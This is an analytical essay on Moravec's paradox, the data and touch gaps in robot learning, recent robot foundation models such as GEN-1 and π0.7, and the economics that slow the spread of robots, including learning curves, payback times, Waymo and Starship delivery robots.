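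The example shows only that selection could create the paradox. An older blog post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes much the same argument as Narayanan but guesses that the true correlation is close to zero. No one can settle this by counting all tasks, because there is no natural way to count them. For example, measuring the brightness of a million images could count as one easy task or as a million.

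Some of the selection is legitimate in a forecast about jobs. Employers do not pay people to do what a cheap program already does, so most tasks that are easy for both people and machines have already disappeared from the labour market. Tasks that nobody can do, such as reading an undeciphered script, never became jobs. The work people are still paid for could therefore show something like the paradox even if the set of all possible tasks did not.

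Narayanan also objects that a hard problem can become much easier with little warning. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) dramatically improved object recognition. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but they needed graphics chips that researchers only later thought of using. He warns that the same could happen in robotics, and that relying on the paradox to rule it out gives false comfort.

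This is a good argument against using the paradox to set dates, but a weaker one against using it to predict the order of automation. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Perception did come later, by about sixty years, and it is still incomplete. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of puzzle. Anyone can find a gap like this by choosing the right puzzles, so the result shows that large weaknesses in perception remain, but not how typical they are.

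Finally, Narayanan disputes that reasoning is easy for AI. Moravec was thinking of 1970s programs that could do things like plan how to stack blocks, but these worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules. Law, medicine and running a company are open-ended. An AI can play millions of games of chess and find out at once who won, but nobody can tell it quickly and reliably which of a million legal arguments are good. Narayanan also suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill and might depend on the older abilities that Moravec contrasted with it.

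The last suggestion has become harder to defend, since systems that have never controlled a body now do research-level mathematics. They did learn from text written by people with bodies, however, and may have acquired some of the same foundation indirectly. His point about feedback has held up better. Mathematicians can check a proof much more reliably than lawyers can check a legal strategy, so Narayanan's reasoning also implies that AI should advance faster in mathematics than in law. If ease of checking explains the order in which cognitive tasks are automated, evolution may have little to do with that order.

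### What a fair test would look like

The researchers would need a list of tasks drawn up without AI in mind, such as the catalogue that Schaal used, and would take a random sample from it. They would measure human difficulty by, for example, how long a typical person needs to train to reach a set standard, and AI difficulty by what it costs to build a system that reaches the same standard, including a robot if the task is physical. To test Erdil's signal, they would also record the gap between median and best performers, publish the order of automation it implies, and wait to see whether automation follows it. They should compare that order with one based only on how much training data exists. Text and code are plentiful while recordings of skilled movement are scarce, so data alone might predict the order just as well as the evolutionary explanation does.

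Several studies from 2026 cover parts of this, though none involves robots. In the most informative one, Wang and colleagues gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. Everyone could solve the puzzles reliably, so the researchers measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within each type, people and models tended to find the same puzzles hard, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. The reversal came mostly from arithmetic puzzles, which were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, and from mazes, which were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

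Both sides can therefore find support in the same data. Harder mazes are harder for both people and AI, which contradicts the broad version of the paradox. But the difference between mazes and arithmetic fits Moravec's claim about different kinds of skill. Neither result would surprise Erdil, who thinks that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are related, but that evolution obscures the connection by favoring some human skills over others. However, the negative correlation depends on the researchers' choice of only five types of puzzle, and replacing the arithmetic puzzles with another type might have removed it.

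Other studies mostly find that the same tasks are hard for people and AI. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six cognitive tasks and found a positive correlation across the tasks, which tended to be stronger for better models. The models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation (imagining an object from another angle). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that people rated as hard, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, as were 44.4% of the tasks that people rated as easy. The easy tasks that the agents failed often needed close coordination between seeing and acting, which hints that Moravec's paradox also applies within office software.

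*CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models understand what people think and feel, also found that models and human experts mostly had trouble with the same tasks. On a few tasks, the experts agreed on every answer while the models scored below 30%, which the paper attributes to Moravec's paradox. This is a small example of the selection Narayanan complains about, because the paper applies the label to the exceptions and has none for the many tasks that models and experts found similarly difficult.

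### How far the paradox can guide forecasts

The narrow version of Moravec's paradox is accurate as a description of the past. Computers mastered arithmetic first, then draughts and chess, much later object recognition and fluent language, and now a good deal of programming and mathematics, while skilled manual work remains largely out of reach. This history gives some reason to expect plumbers to keep their work longer than programmers. But it only weakly supports a general law, because it covers only a handful of separate kinds of skill, and evolutionary age, the supply of data and the ease of checking answers can each explain when most of them were automated.

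The record is even less useful for predicting how long the delay will last. Moravec knew better than almost anyone how hard perception and movement were, yet he still expected robots too soon. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* he reported that the near-term projections in *Mind Children* had held up well with one big exception: there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. The researchers who treated computer vision as a distant goal in 2010 made the opposite mistake. Erdil's version of the argument does not provide a date either. It attributes the delay to better algorithms in the brain, and nobody knows how soon researchers will match them or find enough data to do without them. Even then, companies would need years to build and install the machines.

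The paradox also applies only to physical work that machines do in roughly the way people do it. Farming needed far fewer workers long before computers could write a letter, because a combine harvester does not have to see or move like a farm worker. Most industrial robots need little perception because engineers have arranged for each part to arrive in the same position. A robot that could repair the pipes in any older house would need something like a plumber's eyes and hands, but a factory that makes whole bathrooms for new buildings can avoid much of that difficulty by putting every pipe in the same place.

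## Why robots learn physical skills more slowly than models learn language and code

Engineers cannot program a robot's movements in advance for folding a towel, because a towel can crumple in countless ways. Companies now train robot foundation models for tasks like this. These are large neural networks that learn from many robots and tasks, and turn camera images and instructions into movements. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robot companies started without a similar stock of recorded movements, and collecting one is slow.

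### How a robot foundation model works

π0.7, a model that the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, has two parts. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, one is Google's open Gemma 3 language model, with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other is a smaller network of 860 million parameters that generates the motions. The first part processes the camera images along with an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and the second produces a short sequence of joint movements, typically covering a second or so. The robot makes those movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

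A language model picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed list. This suits text better than motors, which can turn to any angle and need new commands many times a second. *Robotics* (Vuong and Springenberg, 2025), a talk about Physical Intelligence's earlier models, describes a method that avoids this problem, called flow matching. The network starts with random numbers and adjusts them over a few steps until they form a smooth movement.

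Robots learn physical skills mostly by imitation. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson on the usual form of teleoperation: a person moves one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy mirrors it. Engineers record the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, then train a network to mimic the recordings. Some companies instead record people using their own hands. Tesla's workers, for example, wear helmets and backpacks with cameras while they fold T-shirts. Robots can also practise in simulation, or learn by trial and error, where training scores each attempt and makes the more successful movements more likely.

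To train π0.7, Physical Intelligence combined recordings from many robots, data from people, and episodes that robots had produced on their own. The company found that pooling this data alone gave poor results, and that it had to add varied context to the instructions during training.

Trial and error is much easier with code than with physical tasks. According to the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, companies have a language model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice task. Attempts at a programming task can run in parallel on servers, and automatic tests can check them. A thousand attempts at folding a cardboard box, at half a minute each, would take one robot more than eight hours, and someone would have to flatten the box again after every success.

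### The data gap

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gives the best-known estimate of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He reckons that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote amounted to about one year, counting only recordings that combine video with a robot's motion commands.

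Both figures are easy to check roughly. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 126 million words a year. In 100,000 years, that comes to 12.6 trillion words, or around 17 trillion tokens. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is at the low end. For the robot figure, AI Engineer (2025), which hosted Vuong and Springenberg's talk, reports that Physical Intelligence had about 10,000 hours of successful episodes after six months of collecting. That is a little over a year of continuous recording. Open X-Embodiment, the largest public collection when the company started, had about 3,800 hours, mostly from laboratories.

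At the current rate of data collection, Goldberg remarks, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. But companies can collect data faster, and *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how much faster. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Llama 2, a language model from 2023. One robot yielding ten useful tokens a second would need about 6,300 years of continuous work, or 70,000 years allowing for downtime and useless footage. A thousand robots would need 70 years. The essay then assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data, and divides by ten for each. This reduces the time to 0.7 years, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

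The last step overstates the amount of data. One year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years of data, not 100, so the thousand robots would need a little over three years. They would need nearly 30 years to reach the 17 trillion tokens that Goldberg's figure implies. Ten thousand robots could do that in three years, and a fleet of that size is now plausible. According to Counterpoint, about 6,000 humanoids went into data production and research in the first half of 2026.

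The variety of robot data is harder to increase than the volume. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset he uses for his comparison, but sorting parcels teaches a robot little about wiring a fuse box. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs that pay for themselves, combining learning with conventional engineering, and using the data from each job to expand into neighbouring ones. Ambi follows this plan, so he has both experience with it and a commercial interest in it.

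He is sceptical that simulation or YouTube videos can replace robot recordings. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but a flat image does not show the exact three-dimensional motion of each finger. Simulation of these tasks may be improving. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post for the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. Nvidia sells much of the technology for this, so the post is weak evidence that the problem is solved.

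The start-up Generalist went further, announcing that robotics was "no longer limited by data". According to *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company had 270,000 hours of manipulation data by November 2025 and was adding over 10,000 hours a week. Five months later it had more than half a million hours, or 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. Generalist also collects its data from devices worn by people, so it would not count as robot data by Goldberg's definition. Whether it can replace robot data depends on how well models trained on it work.

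Robots might also need far less data if they learned more efficiently. *The data black hole at the center of AI* notes that a person can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, and that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training, that is at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. Larger models alone would not fix this. The essay uses a published formula for language models to calculate that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. Erdil reached a similar conclusion from his estimates of the brain, so two separate arguments suggest that better learning methods matter more than better recordings.

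Goldberg gives another reason why movement might need more examples than language. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from about 20,000 common words, while a hand has perhaps 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom. These counts don't settle the question, because language also has a huge number of possibilities. If each of 20 joints had ten positions, the hand would have 10<sup>20</sup> postures, but five words chosen from 20,000 already allow about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> combinations. A movement is a sequence of postures, so the number of possible movements is much higher. But most sequences of postures are useless, as are most strings of words, and a learner can ignore them.

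### Touch

Brooks thinks much of the new data is the wrong kind because it leaves out touch. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to capture and transmit them. Telephone companies, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs to understand it. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

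The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden that show how much these receptors matter. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

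But she does light it, so the comparison is better evidence that touch speeds up fine work than that fine work requires it. The rest of her hand could still feel, however, so the comparison understates what a robot with no touch at all would lack. A robot that took four times as long could still be worth using if it were cheap and could work through the night.

Critics of Brooks have suggested that other senses can make up for a robot's limited sense of touch. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, describes a comparison with self-driving cars. Their cameras cannot match the human eye, but they also have radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser). A robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses,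 which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. However, users can feel some of the load through the cable and the rest of the body, which a robot could match only with force sensors in its arm.

Holson also proposed a humanoid "Olympics" of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Brooks cites it to show how far robots have to go. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence claimed, in a post called "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics", to have solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model (training it further on specific tasks). If the claim is right, vision-based learning has advanced further than Brooks's essay suggests. But the model needed extra training for these tasks, so robots are still some way from being able to do whatever an eight-year-old can.

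Brooks is open to robots learning, and praises an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm away. The robot hand copies the person's movements while its sensors record what it touches. But he expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it does not build humanoids.

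### Reliability

Even a skilled robot can be useless if it makes mistakes too often. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish the job only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the time. To finish 90% of jobs, it must succeed at about 99.9% of steps, which means cutting its failure rate tenfold. It can also reach 90% by noticing and correcting nine out of ten mistakes, because only 0.1% of steps then end in a lasting failure.

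Programming also takes many steps, but a programmer can usually return to an earlier version of the code, while a plumber who cuts a pipe too short needs a new one. The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on how serious a mistake is. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and remain useful because people help when something goes wrong. The same rate would be unacceptable for a robot that carried molten metal.

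Nobody can easily predict how long the last improvements in reliability will take. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, and that forecasting when it would reach 99.99% was very hard. A robotics company that reports handling 99% of cases today could be close to a useful product or many years away, depending on the job.

### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

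Generalist claims that robot skill now improves predictably with data, as the performance of language models does. It fitted a scaling law of the form L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub>/D)<sup>α</sup> to GEN-0, its model from November 2025. D is the amount of general training data, L is the model's error on a new task after fine-tuning, and D<sub>c</sub> and α are constants that depend on the task. Every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, but progress can be very slow even if the law holds perfectly. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

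The error in this law measures how far the model's next movement is from the one in the recording, not whether the shirt ends up folded. Generalist also tested real robots in blind comparisons and found that models with more general training succeeded more often. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving, which Generalist takes as an echo of Moravec's paradox.

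Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, reports an average success rate of 99%, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without general training. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. The new model also folded a box in about 12 seconds instead of 34. The averages match the three tasks for which the company gives separate figures:

| Success rate reported by Generalist | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
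|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist chose the three tasks itself, so the results do not show how well the model would do on other tasks, and the company acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%. Generalist also shows long runs without human help. In one, a robot folds 86 T-shirts in a row, but a robot with a true success rate of about 96.5% would manage that one time in twenty. Packing 1,800 blocks in a row is much stronger evidence, since a robot with a 99% success rate would almost never do it. The improvement is still large, and because GEN-1's general training used no robot data, it is some of the best evidence that recordings of people can help close Goldberg's gap.

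Physical Intelligence emphasises breadth instead. *π0.7* (2026) tests whether one model can follow varied instructions and recombine its skills on several kinds of robot. In one test, the model folded T-shirts with a type of arm for which it had no laundry data, according to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*. The developers compared the result with that of operators with hundreds of hours of teleoperation experience. The test doesn't show that the model can invent a skill, but it does show a known skill transferring to a new robot, which is useful because each new robot would otherwise need its own recordings. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside customers fine-tune its models on their own robots through a test version of its service, which should make such claims easier to check.

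Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now rank first and second in its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On the five benchmarks it has tracked longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Precision tasks had shown no measurable progress in the year before that. The report attributes the recent jump to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

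This weakens Goldberg's comparison, because if a model that learned mainly from text and images can control a robot better than a model built to do so, some of the 100,000 years of internet data must be useful for movement. Language models can also help by writing robots' control software. Docca describes a growing field in which AI agents write readable code for robots, and Binder notes that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs.

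Playground's figures call for some caution, partly because it sells evaluations to robotics companies. It measures relative capability by the odds of beating π0, a 2024 Physical Intelligence model, and those odds rose more than ninefold in three months. They are now about 104 to 1, so the best system would win around 99% of comparisons, up from about 92% in August. Playground also projects that the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, but this extends a trend only three months old. It reports that robots are still slow, that the smartest systems cost the most to run, and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

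On RoboDojo, a benchmark that tests robot models in simulation, the best success rate was only about 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). A model from the Chinese company Manifold AI achieved this rate, ahead of models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence. The gap between this result and Generalist's 99% probably has much to do with who chose the tasks.

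### Control or bodies

Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use today mainly because the software that controls them isn't good enough. She compares them with self-driving cars, whose software also took longer to develop than the vehicle. Lee puts more weight on the robots' hardware. He notes that the human hand has many touch sensors and degrees of freedom and moves precisely, and that it is hard to pick something up without crushing it. He also doubts that robots can match the human body's durability, though repair costs affect how quickly robots are adopted more than they affect what robots can learn.

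Benchmark results partly support Cotra's view. A benchmark normally keeps the robot the same and changes only the software, so the jump Playground reports must have come mostly from better control. But people design benchmarks around tasks that existing robots have some chance of completing. They would probably leave out a task that no current robot hand can do, and rapid progress on the other tasks would not be evidence about that one.

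Putting a skilled person at the controls is a better way to separate the two. If the person can do the job through the robot and the AI cannot, the problem is control. Binder argues that this test has shown control to be the problem for decades. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. The operator contributes only information, since the machine supplies the force, so an AI that could do every remote job could also do the operator's.

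People can teleoperate a robot through a computer, so teleoperation counts as cognitive work, and an AI that had mastered all cognitive work would, almost by definition, have mastered teleoperation too. The dispute is about the word "all", because an AI that outperformed people at nearly all cognitive work might still be weak at controlling a robot hand in real time, particularly if Moravec was right about which skills are hard for machines.

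Binder's examples also come from jobs where sending a person was impossible or dangerous, so companies accepted slow and expensive machines. Ordinary jobs are a tougher test. If remotely operated humanoids worked well, companies in rich countries could hire operators in poor ones at much lower wages. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for around $13,500, so the price of the robot would not rule this out. Yet few humanoids have gone into factories and warehouses, even for trials. Latency, safety rules and the cost of supervision may explain some of this, but the simplest explanation is that a remotely operated humanoid is still much slower and clumsier than a worker on site, which supports Lee's view.

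A robot can, however, be capable of more than a human operator can make it do. Holson notes that operators feel little of the force the robot applies and struggle to control individual fingers. An AI connected directly to the sensors and motors would not need the operator's clumsy controls. Generalist claims that GEN-1 can already work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. When an operator fails at a task, the cause might therefore be the interface rather than the robot's body.

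Whether hardware or software is the main obstacle varies by job. An excavator already has a better body for digging than any person, and its driver only moves levers and pedals, so automating it is almost entirely a problem of control. The same is true of lorries and cranes. A robot that replaced a technician who crawls under floors to connect fibre-optic cables would need a small, flexible body and good hands, which better software alone would not provide. Mining and large-scale construction could therefore benefit from better AI sooner than repair work in old buildings.

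Companies can also change the job to suit the robot. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms instead of making robots grip handles designed for fingers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

For the jobs that do need good hands, Cotra wonders whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, engineers would already know how to make one and would only need to lower the price through mass production. If no one could build one at any price, robots would need new sensors, motors or materials, and even an AI with perfect control would have to wait for them or invent them.

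## Why machines spread more slowly than software

Even if software could operate any robot as well as a skilled person can, factories and building sites would not change immediately, because someone would still have to build the robots, pay for them and maintain them.

### Copying a model and copying a robot

A trained AI model is a file, and a company with spare chips can load another copy in minutes. Another robot needs motors, batteries, sensors, factory assembly, delivery, installation and eventually repairs. Forethought expects that developers could run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as they had trained it, but that manufacturers would take years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even if the design were perfect.

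The difference compounds when each technology helps to produce more of itself. In the software loop Forethought describes, an AI system finds better ways to train AI, and the more capable system that results can look for further improvements. One round could take months. In the physical loop, robots build factories that make more robots, and a round takes years. A new factory currently takes one to two years to build, though companies have finished very ambitious ones in under a year. Forethought's figures come from a rough research note, but the software loop would still be faster even if they contained large errors.

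The contrast depends on having spare chips. Once every chip is in use, a new copy of a model can run only if an old one stops, and running more copies at once requires building data centres, which can occupy electricians for a year or more. AI reached offices quickly partly because they already had computers and internet connections.

Existing robots can benefit from better software almost as quickly as computers can. Cotra argues that if AI became good enough to operate today's humanoid robots, it might have many to use from the start, since manufacturers are already producing them. This would give AI only a small head start in physical work, because most of the world's five million industrial robots are built to do one job in one place, and new software cannot give them legs or better grippers.

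### Learning curves

Products usually become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. In a learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by the same share each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If the starting cost is C<sub>0</sub> and the share is r, the cost after n doublings is C<sub>0</sub>(1 − r)<sup>n</sup>.

Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs in different industries. The last column converts these estimates into the fall in cost per doubling.

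| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy industries | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Chemical industries | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data, and Forethought does not consider the figure trustworthy. This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of how much manufacturers must produce before most buyers would pay for a robot. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and most buyers would pay only $25,000, so its cost has to halve twice. If each halving takes one doubling of total output, manufacturers must raise that output to four times its current level. If each takes three doublings, they must raise it to 64 times that level, and if each takes ten, to about a million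 times.

Early doublings are also much easier than later ones. The Chinese manufacturer Agibot had produced 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times (2026). Going from one robot to 20,000 takes about 14 doublings. Ten more would bring the total to 20 million, and the last doubling would require building 10 million robots.

A learning curve links cost to output, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when costs will fall without also knowing how fast output will grow. That growth depends on buyers, who may wait for the price to fall first. The curve also covers only the cost of making a robot. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, accepts that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but points out that a robot is not worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory. Agibot told Global Times that building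 a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

Binder estimates the price without a learning curve, by comparing a humanoid to a car. Both use much the same kinds of parts, such as metal, motors, batteries and sensors, so he expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars if companies make it in similar numbers. Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000. The comparison is a reasonable guide to the purchase price, but it doesn't show how long the robot would last.

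### When a robot pays for itself

A buyer can estimate how long a robot takes to earn back its price with a short formula:

Payback time in hours = price ÷ (hourly wage replaced × speed relative to a person × share of hours in service − hourly upkeep)

The hours here include those when the robot is idle, and upkeep is the average cost over the same hours. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Forethought imagines a $100,000 humanoid that does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 a year each, because it works day and night and is twice as productive as the average person. It pays for itself in five months. Neither calculation subtracts upkeep.

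The table starts with Binder's case and then changes the assumptions. The later rows are illustrations, not estimates of how any existing robot performs.

| $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour | Value of work per hour | Upkeep per hour | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, all hours (Binder) | $30 | $0 | 1,000 hours, about six weeks |
| Half speed, half the hours | $7.50 | $0 | 4,000 hours, about five and a half months |
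| Half speed, half the hours | $7.50 | $5 | 12,000 hours, about 16 months |
| Half speed, half the hours | $7.50 | $8 | never |

If a technician who costs $30 an hour can look after only six robots, the technician alone adds $5 an hour to the upkeep of each. That comes to almost $44,000 a year, more than the price of the robot, though electricity and spare parts might cost far less. With four robots per technician, the cost rises to $7.50 an hour and cancels out the value of the slow robot's work. A lower price would not help at that point, because even a free robot would earn nothing.

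Solving the control problem would improve most of these numbers, since the robot would work faster and need less supervision. If it worked at full speed for half the hours, with $5 of upkeep, it would pay for itself in about four months. Binder's optimism therefore doesn't depend on his exact figures, though it does require robots that can work long hours without frequent repairs.

### Self-driving cars

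Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). It drove the next 10 million in about a year and had passed 200 million by August 2026. The first decade is weak evidence of how fast a finished machine spreads, because Waymo was still developing its driving software.

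Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week with 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). Weekly rides therefore doubled about every seven months.

Growth then slowed. Waymo's co-chief executive had announced a plan to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Observer, *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What's Next*, 2025), but the last total the company gave that year was just over 500,000. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that rides in California reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, although the third quarter as a whole had 3% fewer rides than the second.

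Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October. The company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a report by the news site Semafor, cited in Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. To reach the first goal, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks, after growing it by a third in the previous eight months.

Some obstacles are physical. Waymo has to buy a vehicle and fit it with computers and sensors for each car it adds (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). It also has to pay for the fleet long before it earns that money back. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Other Bets, the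 Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other ventures, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter.

Machines also face obstacles that have little to do with manufacturing, such as low use. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their Californian miles without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though Waymo may also have been preparing to serve new areas. Either way, driving empty reduces the share of hours a car is in service, which lengthens its payback time.

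Faults in the software also held Waymo back, so its record does not show how much delay would remain after engineers had solved control. The company recalled vehicles in May after a flood washed one off a road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during power cuts. Because the cars share the same software, they share its weaknesses, and the company may have to restrict the whole fleet until it has a fix.

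Tesla expanded faster, though from a tiny base. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. Kothari puts its whole fleet at just over 1,300, based on a tracker that relies partly on crowd-sourced data. Some of the registered cars may therefore not have been in service. Tesla already had car factories, so it could turn cars from its own production lines into taxis. It is unclear whether it can keep growing at this rate, because its service is concentrated in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

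### Starship's delivery robots

Lee's favourite cautionary example is a much simpler machine, the delivery robot. Around 2020 he visited George Mason University to see Starship's robots, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later Starship is far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere.

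Lee says he can't tell exactly why. He doubts the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He suspects a combination of thin profit margins, the human labour needed to maintain the robots, and the engineering work of making them more reliable and easier to repair.

The payback formula shows how such a business could struggle even with a robot that works. Suppose a delivery robot replaces a courier who costs $15 an hour. The robot works half as fast and is busy for four hours a day, around mealtimes, so its work is worth $7.50 per busy hour, or $30 a day. If it also needs an hour of a technician's time each day, at $30 an hour, nothing is left to pay for the robot.

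Starship is only one company, and Lee's explanation is partly a guess. Robots that replace better-paid workers for more hours of the day could spread much faster. But Starship's experience shows that a simple robot can work well without spreading quickly, so a successful demonstration is weak evidence that wide use is a few years away.

### The last 1% of a job

A company can automate most of a job and still need a worker. Lee notes that a simple fixed robot can often do 90% of a task if someone puts a box of parts next to it. Such a robot is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid that could fetch the box itself. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and hire people for the rest.

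The labour needed for the work robots leave undone depends on where that work comes up and whether it can wait. If robots do 99% of the work in a factory with 100 workers, one person can walk from machine to machine and do the rest. At a pumping station with a single attendant, 99% automation leaves about five minutes of work in an eight-hour shift. If those five minutes come without warning and can't wait, the attendant has to stay for the whole shift, and the robot saves nothing in wages.

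Companies can use remote help to avoid keeping a person in every machine, as Waymo does. When one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who usually answers within seconds. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the worker does not steer and the car can reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for Waymo's 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. If each worker cost $30 an hour, remote help would cost about 70 cents per car per hour. The actual cost is probably lower, since about half of the workers are in the Philippines.

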